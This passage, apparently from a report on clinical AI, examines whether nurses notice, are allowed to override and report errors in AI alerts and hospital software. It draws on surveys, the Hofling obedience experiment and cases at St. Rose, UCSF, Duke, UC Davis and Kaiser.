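Hospital records can show that a nurse passed an alert on, but not whether she agreed with it or felt free to refuse. Nurses can report this in surveys, but many of the organisations that run them have a commercial or political interest in the results, and all the surveys rely on self-reporting.

### Alert fatigue and the intention to override

The most detailed survey on overriding is *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* (Clej, Fizedean and colleagues, 2026). It surveyed 239 nurses, 88% of those approached, at a 1,140-bed hospital in Timișoara, Romania, between January and March 2025. The hospital was gradually adding three kinds of AI to its electronic record: colour-coded deterioration scores with prompts to escalate, a tool that reordered task lists by its estimate of how ill each patient was, and suggested text for notes. Only 47 of the nurses had formal training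 in any of these tools, so some answers may reflect general opinions about AI more than experience with it.

The main measure was the intention to override. Nurses read eight short scenarios, each with an AI prompt, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to override, dismiss or modify the recommendation. Total scores could range from 8 to 40. The average was 14.3, or about 1.8 per scenario, so most nurses thought they were unlikely to override. Even the third of nurses with the most alert fatigue averaged 18.9, or 2.4 per scenario, below the midpoint of 3.

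Clej and colleagues then estimated how the override score changed with each factor when the others stayed the same. Moral distress here means the strain of knowing the right thing to do but feeling unable to do it.

| Factor (range of scale) | Difference | Change in override score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert fatigue (12–60) | 5 points higher | +1.6 | 1.0 to 2.3 |
| Moral distress (10–50) | 5 points higher | +1.1 | 0.4 to 1.9 |
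| Psychological safety (7–35) | 5 points higher | −1.1 | −1.9 to −0.3 |
| Resilience (0–40) | 5 points higher | −0.7 | −1.4 to −0.1 |
| Mental workload (6–60) | 5 points higher | +0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Sleep problems (0–21) | 3 points higher | +0.4 | 0.0 to 0.7 |
| Type of unit | Critical care instead of a ward | +1.8 | 0.1 to 3.5 |

Age, sex, education and shift pattern made no significant difference. The whole model explained 34% of the variation between nurses. The researchers call the two largest associations, with alert fatigue and moral distress, small to moderate.

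Part of the link between alert fatigue and rejecting AI may come from overlap in the questions. The fatigue scale includes a statement about dismissing on-screen alerts without fully reading them, so a nurse who habitually dismisses alerts would score high on both measures. The direction of the link is also uncertain because nurses answered all the questions in one sitting. Fatigue may lead nurses to reject AI, but nurses who already distrust AI may also find its alerts more tiring.

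Moral distress statistically accounted for about a third of the association between alert fatigue and the intention to override. This indirect link was weaker where nurses felt psychologically safer (0.041 in standardised units) than where they felt less safe (0.142). These figures imply a drop of about 0.05 for each standard deviation increase in psychological safety, but the paper also reports a drop of 0.014, so its size is unclear.

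The study's best-known result is that nurses fell into three groups: 26.8% over-trusting, 41.0% balanced and 32.2% resistant. The names are misleading. The statistical method sorted nurses by alert fatigue, moral distress, workload, psychological safety, resilience and sleep, without using any measure of trust. Clej and colleagues then named the groups by comparing their scores for trust and intention to override. The "over-trusting" nurses were the least strained and the least inclined to override. They also scored highest on a trust scale, but elsewhere the paper treats high scores on that scale as a sign of balanced trust. Nothing in the data shows that these nurses would follow wrong advice. A rested nurse who rarely expects to override could be the best on the ward at checking the AI.

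Nurses also may not do what they intend. A nurse may mean to dismiss an alert but comply when a charge nurse is watching, or mean to follow it but be too busy. Clej and colleagues could not compare answers with actions because they had no logs of how many alerts each nurse received or overrode. The questionnaire was anonymous, which encourages honest answers but would have made it hard to match them to a log.

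The scale also cannot distinguish catching an error from making one. In one scenario, a risk score marks a stable patient as high-risk, and the nurse rates how likely she is to dismiss it. Her answer gets the same score whether the patient stays well, which would make dismissing the alert correct, or is about to deteriorate, which would make the alert a true warning. Every scenario also contains a prompt, so the scale does not cover patients whom the software misses.

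### Whether nurses disagree with the software

The most quoted figures on nurses' disagreement with AI come from National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the US. It surveyed 1,042 nurses in 2023 and more than 2,300 of its members between 18 January and 4 March 2024. In the 2023 survey, 24% of nurses said AI had steered them towards choices that they considered "not in the best interest of patients", given their clinical judgment and professional role, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*. The question covered staffing as well as patient care.

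The 2024 survey asked about particular tools, and its headline percentages cover only nurses whose employers used them. The last column below shows the approximate share of all respondents.

| What nurses reported | Who the percentage covers | Share | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI prompted choices against patients' interests (2023) | Everyone | 24% | 24% |
| Own assessment does not match the computer's acuity score (2024) | The half whose employers use such scores | 69% | About 35% |
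| Own assessment does not match an automated handoff report (2024) | The roughly 12% who get such reports | 48% | About 6% |

An acuity score estimates how ill or fragile a patient is, and hospitals use it to predict how many hours of nursing the patient will need. The union argues that the score leaves out emotional and educational needs and depends on nurses charting in real time, which they rarely manage when short-staffed. That is plausible, but a reported mismatch doesn't show whether the nurse or the score was right, or whether the nurse disagrees with the score once a month or every shift. The dispute is also partly about staffing, because a higher score can justify more staff.

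The union has a clear stake in the answers. Its executive director, Castillo (2023), asked Congress in her *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* for legal rights to override AI and to bargain over its introduction. When the union published the 2024 results, it called for an immediate pause on AI in health care. Mills Rodrigo, in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, describes the union as more critical of AI than other US unions and keen for hospitals to hire more nurses instead. The 2,300 respondents were about 1% of the union's nearly 225,000 members, and those most worried about AI had the most reason to reply.

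A union survey can be designed to reduce this problem. For the Massachusetts Nurses Association's *Mass Nurses Warn of Declining Patient Care Quality, Unsafe Staffing* (2026), a polling firm selected nurses at random from the state's register, and 53% of the 484 who answered did not belong to the union. The survey was mostly about staffing and violence, but Hoodline's *Beacon Hill Showdown* (2026) reports that many respondents also felt unprepared for a rapid expansion of AI.

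Companies ran most of the other large surveys of 2026, and they have interests too. Incredible Health's *Annual State of Nursing Report* (2026) covers 2,240 US nurses. The company sells recruitment services and AI agents to hospitals. *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust* (2026) reports a survey by Nurse.org, a nursing website. McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI* covers more than 500 US nurses. McKinsey, a consultancy, advises hospitals on the kind of redesign the article recommends. *Clinician of the Future 2026* (2026) is a survey by Elsevier, a publisher that sells clinical reference tools. According to TechTarget's *Less than half of nurses are using AI, despite interest*, the sample included 692 nurses, and the clinicians as a whole came from 118 countries. Twenter's *Nurses' daily AI use doubles* (2026) gives the most recent figure,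 from October.

| Survey | What it counted | Share of nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse.org | Personally used AI at work in the past 30 days | 25% |
| Twenter | Use AI daily | 32%, double the earlier figure |
| *Clinician of the Future 2026* | Use AI for work | 41% |
| Incredible Health | Use AI at work | 44%, up from 15% a year earlier |
| McKinsey | Use AI to any degree | 77% |

Use is clearly rising, but the surveys' figures vary too much to give one reliable estimate. Differences in how the surveys worded their questions and recruited nurses probably explain much of the variation.

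These percentages are also a poor measure of how many nurses have AI output to check. Nurses mostly use AI for charting, patient education and looking things up, and only 13% of the users in Incredible Health's survey used it for clinical decision support. Many of them choose to open a general-purpose chatbot, but a deterioration alert appears without the nurse asking for it, and she may not know that AI produced it. In the Nurse.org survey, 68% of nurses said they had not used AI at work in the past month, and only 15% of intensive care nurses said they had. Yet about seven in ten US hospitals already ran predictive models in 2024, so some nurses may be checking AI without counting themselves as users.

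Nurses doubt AI's accuracy but do not reject it outright. In Nurse.org's survey, only 22% of respondents trusted AI to support safe care, while nearly 40% distrusted it and 39% were unsure. In Elsevier's global survey, 42% of nurses called AI tools trustworthy. In the McKinsey survey, accuracy was the most common concern, named by 33%, but more than 80% thought AI could improve care at least somewhat. An earlier McKinsey survey, *The pulse of nurses' perspectives on AI in healthcare delivery*, found that 64% wanted more AI tools at work.

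According to Nurse.org, 53% of nurses who used AI trusted it, compared with 12% of those who did not use it. Good experiences with AI may have built that trust, or nurses who already trusted AI may have been more likely to use it. Nurses may also stop looking for errors once a tool becomes familiar, in which case rising use would weaken the human check.

In *Nurses' Experiences With Artificial Intelligence*, Alanazi, Tawfik and colleagues (2026) surveyed 210 intensive care nurses at six hospitals in Egypt and interviewed 14. The interviewed nurses found AI helpful for alerts and reviewing information, but had similar worries about trusting it and relying on it too much. In Egypt, 81% of the nurses had received some training or support with AI, whereas a fifth of those in Timișoara had formal training, so the worries are not limited to untrained nurses. The study recruited only nurses who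 reported some exposure to AI, and it too had no system logs.

Surveys of nurses' disagreements with algorithms can miss the nurses who pose the greatest risk, those who trust the algorithm over their own observations and so have no disagreement to report. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses in Michigan and is a vice president of National Nurses United, told The Wall Street Journal that newer nurses often do this.

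### Whether they may override it

The union's 2023 survey put the question most directly, but only to the 24% whom AI had prompted to act against their judgment. That is about 250 nurses. Of these:

- 17% said they were free to override the algorithm (about 43 nurses)
- 34% said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor (about 85)
- 31% said they were not allowed to override it (about 78)

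The published figures leave out the remaining 18%. Of everyone surveyed, about 4% had met a recommendation they thought harmful and could freely override it, 8% needed permission and 7% could not override it. The other three quarters reported no such conflict, so the survey does not show whether they would have been allowed to override a recommendation.

Needing permission does not make a catch impossible, but the nurse then depends on someone else to answer in time and agree.

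In the 2024 survey, 29% of nurses at facilities where devices record images or sounds to assess pain or wounds said they could not change the resulting assessments. The earlier figure, that 40% of nurses at facilities with predictive scores could not modify them, comes from the same survey. These percentages cannot be compared with the 2023 results to show a trend, because the questions and respondents differed. A nurse who cannot edit a score may still be free to ignore it.

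In surveys, nurses describe the rules as they understand them. Melissa Beebe, the UC Davis nurse whose unit tried the BioButton, told the Journal that hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol after an alert unless a physician approved an override. UC Davis said its protocols were recommended but not required. Whichever account is right, a nurse acts on her own understanding of the rule. The hospital has to change the rule if it is strict, or make sure nurses know if it is flexible.

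Misunderstandings of this kind are probably common. In a survey by Incredible Health, only 8% of nurses said their employer had communicated a clear AI strategy for their role, and one in five said tools "just appear" without a plan or explanation. Where AI was already in use, still only 17% called the strategy clear.

The newer surveys focus more on whether nurses help to choose AI tools. In Nurse.org's survey, 19% believed nurses had meaningful input. Axios' *Nurse AI adoption lags behind doctors* (2026) reports that 41% in Elsevier's survey said organisational decisions did not reflect their views enough. In the Incredible Health survey, 74% of nurses whose employers had consulted them about tools trusted the tools, compared with 38% of those never consulted, which suggests that consultation may improve trust. But nurses who help to choose a sepsis model may still have no authority to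 reject its alerts. The union's figures therefore remain the most direct evidence on whether nurses are allowed to reject AI outputs, though they predate much of the recent growth in use.

### Whether they fear the consequences

There is much less evidence on fear of punishment. Beebe said she could face discipline if she overrode a sepsis alert and was wrong. UC Davis replied that it does not discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless they do something "blatantly against standards of care". Other clinicians described pressure from administrators to defer to the software, but the union's published results do not include the share of nurses who felt this pressure.

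The Timișoara study measured psychological safety, which is closely related to fear. Scores averaged 23.1 out of 35, or 3.3 on a five-point scale, slightly above the midpoint. The questions were about speaking up and admitting errors in general, so a nurse could feel safe questioning a colleague but still expect trouble for ignoring an AI alert. Nurse leaders on each unit distributed the questionnaire, and although managers could not see individual answers, nurses who feared their managers might have doubted this.

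Other surveys describe conditions that could reasonably make nurses afraid. *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) covers a survey in which 65% of respondents reported behavioural tracking. Call centre nurses at Kaiser Permanente complained that surveillance tools and AI put speed and cost savings ahead of quality and safety, according to The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026). A nurse who knows that her employer records her decisions may expect someone to question an override, even though tracking is not itself punishment.

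Nurses also worry about legal responsibility. Black Book Research, a market research firm, surveyed 118 nurse managers for its *Nurses Week Report* (2026) and found them open to AI documentation only if it did not shift legal or audit risk to bedside staff. In Massachusetts, 72% of nurses feared that unsafe staffing could put their licence at risk. Neither result is about overriding AI. On that subject, a hospital most needs to know what share of its own nurses expect to be disciplined if they override the software and turn out to be wrong, and it could find out by asking them one anonymous question.

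### Why the answers give no catch rate

Surveys are a good way to study permission and fear because a nurse's belief that she may not override an alert can stop her from doing so, even if the belief is mistaken. They can't measure what share of errors nurses catch, because nurses can report the errors they noticed but not the ones they missed.

Some surveys produce numbers that look like catch rates. In Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, 77% of clinicians said they verify AI output, largely by consulting databases such as UpToDate, which Wolters Kluwer sells. In a survey by Philips, which makes patient monitors, 65% of health professionals said they had corrected AI-generated misinformation, according to eMarketer's *Nurses' AI use surges, but training and time-savings lag as skepticism remains*.

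Suppose that 100 nurses each meet ten AI errors, and 65 of them correct at least one while the rest correct none. In a survey, 65% could truthfully say they have corrected AI, whether those nurses each corrected one error or all ten. The catch rate would be 6.5% in the first case and 65% in the second. Some of the corrections might also be wrong, which nurses would have no reason to report.

Answers about trust are no better a substitute for observing behavior, since participants in the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues often accepted advice they distrusted. Clej and colleagues call for studies that combine questionnaires with override records. Such studies would show whether nurses who say they would dismiss alerts do so, but someone would still have to review patients' charts to find out which alerts were wrong.

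## Ward observation and individual cases

Ward observations and nurses' accounts of particular shifts can show some of what happens between a nurse's first doubt about the software and the patient's treatment. Surveys and logs don't capture this. In these accounts, a good reason to doubt the software is often not enough to change the treatment. The outcome also depends on who is nearby, how senior they are, and what the routine requires next.

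### A sepsis flag and a dialysis catheter

Adam Hart, the emergency nurse in Nevada who refused to give fluids after a sepsis flag, has worked at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson for 14 years. He told Scientific American that a few years ago he was helping out in the emergency department, listening to an ambulance report on an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, when the hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse, who runs the shift, followed protocol and told him to get her into a room immediately, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids.

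When Hart examined the woman, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Intravenous fluids raise blood pressure by adding volume to the blood, and healthy kidneys later remove the excess. Hers could not remove it fast enough, so Hart warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

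Hart completed the first three steps of the check himself. He knew about the alert, found information that the order did not reflect, and judged that the order was wrong. The next step was to get permission to act, but the charge nurse overruled him. The physician then gave him permission and ordered a different treatment in time for the patient to benefit.

Without the physician, Hart's refusal would not have prevented the charge nurse from starting the fluids or asking another nurse to do it. Even if everyone had refused, the woman would still have had dangerously low blood pressure, and a nurse cannot normally prescribe dopamine. Hart would have had to leave her or send someone to find a doctor, and then persuade that doctor. A refusal protects a patient like this only if someone who can order a different treatment learns of it quickly, and here a physician happened to be within earshot.

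It is less clear whether the software was wrong. Low blood pressure is a sign of sepsis, and the published account does not say whether the woman had sepsis. If she did, the alert was correct and the mistake was in the protocol, which required the same treatment after every alert. A hospital that audited only the accuracy of its alerts could then record the case as a correct alert that a nurse failed to follow. No one can know whether the fluids would have harmed her, but the physician's choice of drug suggests that Hart's concern was reasonable.

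The hospital would not comment on a specific case and gave only its general position that AI does not supersede staff judgment. In Hart's account, the charge nurse cited the alert as the reason to set his judgment aside. Both accounts can be true, because a hospital's general policy on AI does not specify what a charge nurse should do when a bedside nurse objects to a protocol.

### Thirty-nine tablets

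In his book *The Digital Doctor*, Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), describes a nurse whose doubt did not prevent an overdose. HealthLeaders' *How medical tech gave a patient a massive overdose* (2015) reports that Pablo Garcia, a 16-year-old with a rare genetic disease, went into UCSF's children's hospital for a routine colonoscopy in July 2013. His electronic prescription was for 39 tablets of the antibiotic Septra. His nurse, Brooke Levitt, had joined the hospital straight from nursing school about ten months earlier, according to *The Nurse*, an extract from the book published by O'Reilly.

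The dose seemed high to Levitt. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that she thought of asking the head nurse but did not because the head nurse was busy. She scanned the barcode on the first tablet, and the system confirmed that the intended dose was 39 tablets. She thought the boy might be in a research programme, and she gave him all the tablets. Hours later he had a major seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

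The software involved was conventional, not clinical AI, since it had not learned from data and made no predictions. Telecare Aware's *Weekend Must Read* quotes Wachter as writing that the error began when a young physician used the electronic health record. The later systems carried the wrong order to the bedside.

The barcode scan could not have stopped this error because it only checked the drug against the order, and the order itself was wrong. The scan may have felt to Levitt like a second opinion, but it relied on the same order. The log would have shown a nurse following the procedure correctly, and the Dutch observers who recorded workarounds in barcode scanning would have found none here.

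| Step | Hart | Levitt |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the output | Yes, the charge nurse passed it on | Yes, she saw the dose |
| Has independent information | A dialysis catheter | A sense that 39 tablets was a lot |
| Judges the software wrong | Yes | Suspected it, then found an explanation |
| Is allowed to act | Overruled, until a physician agreed | Free to ask, but did not |
| Acts in time | Yes, on the physician's order | No |

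Levitt ignored her doubt without being told to, which Wachter attributes to automation bias. He told GBH that people defer to technology because they have become "so used to it being righter than we are". It also mattered that the head nurse was busy, because asking her would have meant interrupting her, which might have been embarrassing for a new nurse. The scan gave Levitt a reason not to ask.

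Experience may explain part of the difference between the two nurses. Hart could name a specific danger, which is easier to defend than an impression that a number looks high. But the two cases differ in almost every way, so they can't show how much his extra years helped. Despite his experience, Hart still needed a physician to overhear him.

### Orders from an unknown doctor

In 1966, long before hospitals had sepsis alerts, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published a field experiment on how nurses respond to rank. A researcher phoned 22 nurses on night duty, introduced himself to each as Dr Smith, and asked her to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten. He said he was in a hurry and would sign the authorisation later. The drug was fictitious, but the medicine cabinet held a bottle of it labelled with a daily maximum of 10 mg. Hospital rules also barred nurses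 from taking such orders by phone.

Twenty-one of the 22 nurses went to give the drug. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, 11 of them said afterwards that they had been aware of the dosage. The other ten had not noticed it and assumed that a doctor's order must be safe. So about half of those who complied had the information they needed to object, as Levitt did. In interviews, nurses said that doctors often gave orders by phone and became seriously annoyed if a nurse did not obey.

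The researchers also asked 33 other nurses what they would do in that situation, and 31 (94%) said they would refuse. Only one nurse in 22 (5%) actually refused. This is a good reason to be careful with surveys that ask nurses whether they would override an AI alert.

A 1977 experiment by Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson had nearly the opposite result. Only two of 18 nurses prepared an inappropriate dose as ordered, and the other 16 tried to check the order, according to Spiegeloog, a psychology magazine in Amsterdam. Unlike Hofling's nurses, these nurses knew the drug and could consult colleagues. Both samples were small, but the difference between 95% and 11% compliance is far too large to be due to chance.

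The comparison shows that obedience depends heavily on the situation, but not which change mattered most, because Rank and Jacobson changed both conditions at once and 11 years had passed.

Neither experiment involved software, but their conditions are useful for thinking about AI. A sepsis score resembles Astroten because the nurse has no knowledge of her own to test it against, and at night she may have nobody to ask. An overdose of a common antibiotic looks more like the 1977 version. Levitt still gave the overdose, which suggests that colleagues help only if a nurse feels able to interrupt them.

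An AI alert may be harder to refuse than Dr Smith's order in one respect. Hart had to depart from the protocol to refuse the alert, whereas the hospital's rules required Hofling's nurses to refuse the order.

Recent research on speaking up relies mostly on questionnaires and interviews. These help explain why nurses stay silent, but they can't measure how many would give the fluids if a charge nurse insisted. A simulation could measure this by having an actor, as the charge nurse, insist on the alert's protocol when it is plainly wrong for the patient.

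### Passing alerts upwards at Duke

At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, nurses had to pass AI alerts up the hierarchy. *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* (Hao, 2023) reports that Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning model Duke built on its own patients' records, went live in the emergency department in November 2018. An older pop-up alert had fired more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and staff had cancelled 86% of the notifications.

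Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019), who built the new tool, describe how it works in *The Human Body is a Black Box*. The model scores each patient every hour. An iPad app shows patients in red if their score is above 60% and in black if they already meet the criteria for sepsis. A rapid response nurse watches the app and must phone the emergency department's attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient, about everyone in red or black. The nurse may not diagnose or treat sepsis. A patient moves to another page of the app only after the call.

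At the 60% threshold, the model's positive predictive value was 20%, so about four in five high-risk alerts were false. A nurse who thought such an alert was false still had to call. She could share her doubts with the physician, but she had no formal power to screen the alert out, unlike the remote nurses in Kaiser's early warning system.

The calls also reversed the usual chain of command. One nurse remembered thinking "Are you kidding me?" when she learned that nurses would be phoning attending physicians. Hao reports that the two groups worked in different parts of the hospital and often didn't know each other. Royer (2020), summarizing the project's main study, points out that the nurses were not seeing the patients either. They made the calls based on a model's output, which came without reasons.

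That study was *Repairing Innovation* (2020), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins. Elish had independent funding, and the fieldwork at Duke included 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. Elish and Watkins describe much of what the nurses did as "repair work", by which they mean mending working relationships that a new technology has disrupted.

Nurses began opening the patient's chart before calling the doctor, a step the designers had not planned, so that they could answer questions and present the whole clinical picture. Dina Sarro, who co-led the nurses, told WIRED (*AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*) that she had no good answer when doctors asked why the model had flagged someone, so the nurses gathered information "to arm ourselves for that phone call". They learned which times of day to avoid and how to sense whether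 a doctor was in the mood to hear about an algorithm's warning. They also decided to discuss several high-risk patients in a single daily call, when the physicians were least busy. The head nurses held pizza parties to build trust in the tool among their own staff.

This made the alerts more acceptable, but it may have made some of them late. Sendak and colleagues found that sepsis developed on average about two hours after a patient's admission. If nurses kept strictly to one call a day, a patient whom the model flagged just after the call could wait almost 24 hours for the next. Hao does not say whether nurses made exceptions for urgent cases, though they may well have. But a nurse who delays a warning so that a doctor will listen has to do so only because her rank does not guarantee the doctor's attention.

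Reading the chart before calling the physician could also have been a check on the model, because a nurse who found a harmless explanation for a high score could pass it on. But the nurses read the charts largely to prepare to defend the alert, and people preparing a defence tend to look for supporting evidence. The physician may then have heard a persuasive clinical case that had little to do with why the model gave a high score.

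Hardly any of this would appear in the app's records. They could include the model's flag, the call that followed, and whether the patient was moved to the page for treatment or the one for patients who did not need it. There would be no record that a nurse had waited until the physician was free, looked up a laboratory result, or chosen her words to avoid a quarrel. An analyst with only the records would credit the model for the warning and the physician for the decision.

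That omission makes it harder to tell whether the AI worked. Managers at Duke said the tool had greatly improved sepsis care, though Hao describes the early evidence as anecdotal. Elish and Watkins wondered whether the improvement came from the alerts or from nurses repeatedly phoning physicians about sepsis. Another hospital that bought the software without paying for the nurses' time might not get the same benefit.

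### Whose authority an alert carries

At St. Rose and Duke, staff seem to have given a software alert about as much authority as the person who delivered it. At St. Rose, the charge nurse passed the alert to Hart as an instruction, so he had to defy the charge nurse to reject it. At Duke, nurses passed alerts to physicians, who sometimes responded with indifference or suspicion. These are only two hospitals, and their tools and routines also differed, so they are thin evidence for a general rule.

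If the pattern holds, junior staff will find it harder to refuse a false alert when it comes from someone senior, and their own warnings will be easy to dismiss even when the alert is true. Columbia University's hope that a CONCERN score will help junior nurses speak up therefore seems less certain, since the Duke nurses had a score to cite and still felt they needed to support it with evidence from the chart.

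Nurses can also trust an alert because their hospital installed the tool. Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 clinicians for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*. One, a senior oncology nurse, said, "I would trust it if the hospital says it is verified and safe," and added that she could not evaluate an algorithm herself. Her position is sensible, since hospitals should test software before nurses have to use it, but a nurse who doubts an alert must then also doubt the people who approved the tool.

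Some clinicians defer to AI because they think it knows more than they do. One doctor at Duke advised colleagues to trust Sepsis Watch because it was probably smarter than clinicians. In Jordan, an emergency physician in his second year of practice compared AI to "a silent supervisor" and found that reassuring. A consultant surgeon, however, worried that junior doctors may not feel able to question a wrong answer that the AI presents with confidence. Seventeen of the 22 clinicians raised the problem of confident errors. Some of them had little or no direct experience of AI, so their answers are partly predictions.

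Another clinician in the Jordanian study was comfortable with AI that flags an abnormal heart tracing but not with AI that names a drug: "Flagging creates a conversation. Prescribing closes it." Hart's alert began as a flag, and the hospital's protocol attached a treatment to it. By the time he saw the catheter, the charge nurse was treating the decision as settled.

Nurses appear to override AI more easily when the decision is already theirs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Role reconstruction and competency requirements of emergency nurses*, interviewed 22 emergency nurses at two Shanghai hospitals who used AI every day, including tools that suggest how urgently a patient needs care. One described a patient with several illnesses whom the system had assessed inaccurately. The nurse made the triage decision without it, and the account mentions no argument or request for permission.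 Another nurse rechecks the monitoring system's abnormal readings by hand before believing them.

Even there, some nurses felt that their responsibility had grown faster than their authority. One said the triage system made the job feel more like a doctor's, but nurses had to take responsibility without a doctor's authority. Chen and colleagues relied on nurses' memories and did not check whether the nurses' overrides were right. Head nurses drew up the initial list of possible participants, which may have favoured nurses who were comfortable with the technology.

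### Objecting to the tool instead of the alert

Nurses can also question a tool before it is in use. Melissa Beebe, a nurse of 17 years at UC Davis Health and a union representative, used her union contract to request a formal discussion before the hospital introduced the BioButton, a chest-worn sensor, in 2023. UC Davis piloted the device on its bone marrow transplant unit and called it "transformational". Nurses asked how well it would work on different body types and how quickly they would have to respond to its alerts. Beebe told Scientific American that managers had few clear answers, and she felt they saw nurses who asked questions as resistant to technology.

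Managers said the BioButton might help with early detection of bleeding strokes, a particular risk for patients on the unit. It measured heart rate, temperature and breathing, but one of Beebe's objections was that these change late in such a stroke. The device did not record the earlier signs, which are slurred speech, poor balance and difficulty waking the patient. A nurse could notice all of these, unless she took the absence of an alert to mean that she did not need to look.

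The pilot went ahead, and Beebe often followed up alerts that led nowhere. She says the hospital stopped it after about a year. Beebe and the hospital agree that the device added little, but she says nurses outperformed it, while the hospital's statement compares it only with the existing monitors.

It isn't clear whether the nurses' objections affected the decision. Managers may have listened to them or reached the same conclusion independently from the pilot's data. Either way, because the pilot had a real possibility of ending in rejection, it was able to remove the unhelpful alerts for every nurse on the unit at once, which no bedside override can do.

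### When a score follows the nurse

Nurses in Kaiser Permanente's call centres in California say the pressure on them comes from performance scores, whereas most of the pressure in the cases above came from a particular person or a busy shift. The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (July 2026) is based on interviews with seven current and former nurses who give advice by phone. They said that nurses who spend more than 15 minutes on a call routinely face criticism or a performance meeting, and that call length counts towards a monthly score. A nurse who spoke to KFF Health News put the unwritten limit at 12 minutes.

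Pa Vue, a call-centre nurse who has attended some of these meetings as a union representative, said she has seen nurses receive lower scores for following their professional opinion over the software's recommendations. Her own score once fell because she repeated advice to a patient who she feared had a heart problem. The Markup does not say whether the software making the recommendations was AI or a fixed set of rules. In either case, overriding it could lower a nurse's score even when nobody argued with her.

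Time limits also weaken an earlier step of the check, when the nurse gathers information. A nurse on the phone cannot see a catheter or feel a patient's skin, so nearly everything she learns independently of the software comes from conversation. Nurses said they have to follow a script and give no more than two or three pieces of advice, and that calls through an interpreter often take half an hour or more. If they hurry those calls, they are less likely to hear a detail that would show the software's advice is wrong.

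Kaiser also tested an AI tool on these nurses from the summer of 2024 to November 2024. The tool rated the empathy and tone of nurses' and patients' voices. One nurse said it "would grade us wrong all the time". Nurses circulated a petition against it, and union representatives heard that managers might bring it back.

A Kaiser spokesperson disputed the central complaint, saying that Kaiser does not use average call time to assess performance or enforce time limits, and that people review and oversee any tools in its contact centres. Kaiser declined to answer questions about the tone-rating tool. It also told KFF Health News that AI tools do not make medical decisions. This does not settle Vue's allegation, because a nurse can make the decision herself and still be marked down by her employer for disagreeing with the software.

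There is no proof that patients came to harm. The nurses lose contact with patients when the call ends, so they can't know what happened next. A 2024 public records request to the state regulator found no patient complaints about Kaiser's call times, but a patient given hurried advice might not know that a time limit was the reason. The interviews appeared as the nurses' union was starting contract talks in which AI was a likely issue. Several of the nurses were union representatives, who hear about disputed scores far more often than uneventful ones. Kaiser could resolve much of the disagreement by publishing how it calculates the scores.

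### How cases become public

Published cases are not a random sample of what happens on wards. Hart's story is memorable because a nurse refused to follow an AI system and a physician took his side. If a nurse refused to give fluids to a patient who did have sepsis, and the patient got worse without them, the nurse would have much less reason to tell a journalist, and the hospital's lawyers would probably advise everyone else to keep quiet.

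A small difference in nurses' willingness to talk to journalists can badly distort how often they appear to be right. Suppose nurses refuse 100 AI-driven orders and are right 60 times. If one in ten of the nurses who were right tells a journalist, and one in 40 of those who were wrong does, the public hears seven stories, and the nurse is right in six. Readers would conclude that nurses who refuse such orders are right 86% of the time, when the real figure is 60%.

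Missed errors usually become public only when they cause visible harm and somebody is willing to investigate. Pablo Garcia's overdose caused a seizure within hours, and Wachter was a senior physician at the same university who could speak to the nurse involved. If the order had been for twice the normal dose, the boy might have had no symptoms and the error might never have been discovered. Published failures therefore tend to be more dramatic than the errors nurses most often miss, which may be small and plausible.

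Journalists also rarely get both sides, because patient privacy stops hospitals from discussing individual cases. Hart's account of the argument therefore appears without the charge nurse's. Researchers, too, see only a selection of hospitals. Duke's developers asked Elish for help because they expected surprises, and a hospital less interested in how its staff were coping might not have let an anthropologist in.

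The cases are still useful, because one well-documented refusal is enough to prove that a protocol can turn an alert into an order that a nurse cannot easily question. To learn how often that happens, a hospital would have to sample disagreements at random, including those in which the nurse complied and the patient was fine.

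## Whether AI errors are reported

Incident reporting systems should capture the AI errors that journalists never hear about. A nurse who catches an error may give a reason on the override screen or file an incident report with the hospital. The hospital can then inform the vendor, a regulator or a patient safety organisation, which pools confidential reports from many hospitals. Information is lost at each step, and very little about AI gets through the whole process.

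### What the record keeps

If the override screen offers a list of reasons, the nurse can report only the reasons on it. The form in the Michigan children's unit, for example, did not distinguish redundant alerts from wrong ones. A better list could help developers find specific faults, such as alerts set off by breathing treatments.

Somebody also has to check the reasons nurses give against patients' charts before changing a model. In San Diego, nurses sometimes answered that they did not suspect an infection in a patient who had sepsis. A developer who treated every such answer as proof of a false alert would train the model to repeat the nurses' mistakes.

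Nurses make many corrections without recording a reason. When a nurse deletes an invented symptom from an AI-drafted note, the chart is then correct, but unless the hospital keeps the draft, there is no record of the software's error. After Adam Hart refused to give fluids in Nevada, the record may have shown little more than a physician's order for dopamine.

### Who files incident reports

According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), investigators for the inspector general of the US health department identified 299 harm events among 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. In 2023, 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 of these events. The hospitals had not captured 49% of the 266 in any reporting or surveillance system, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%.

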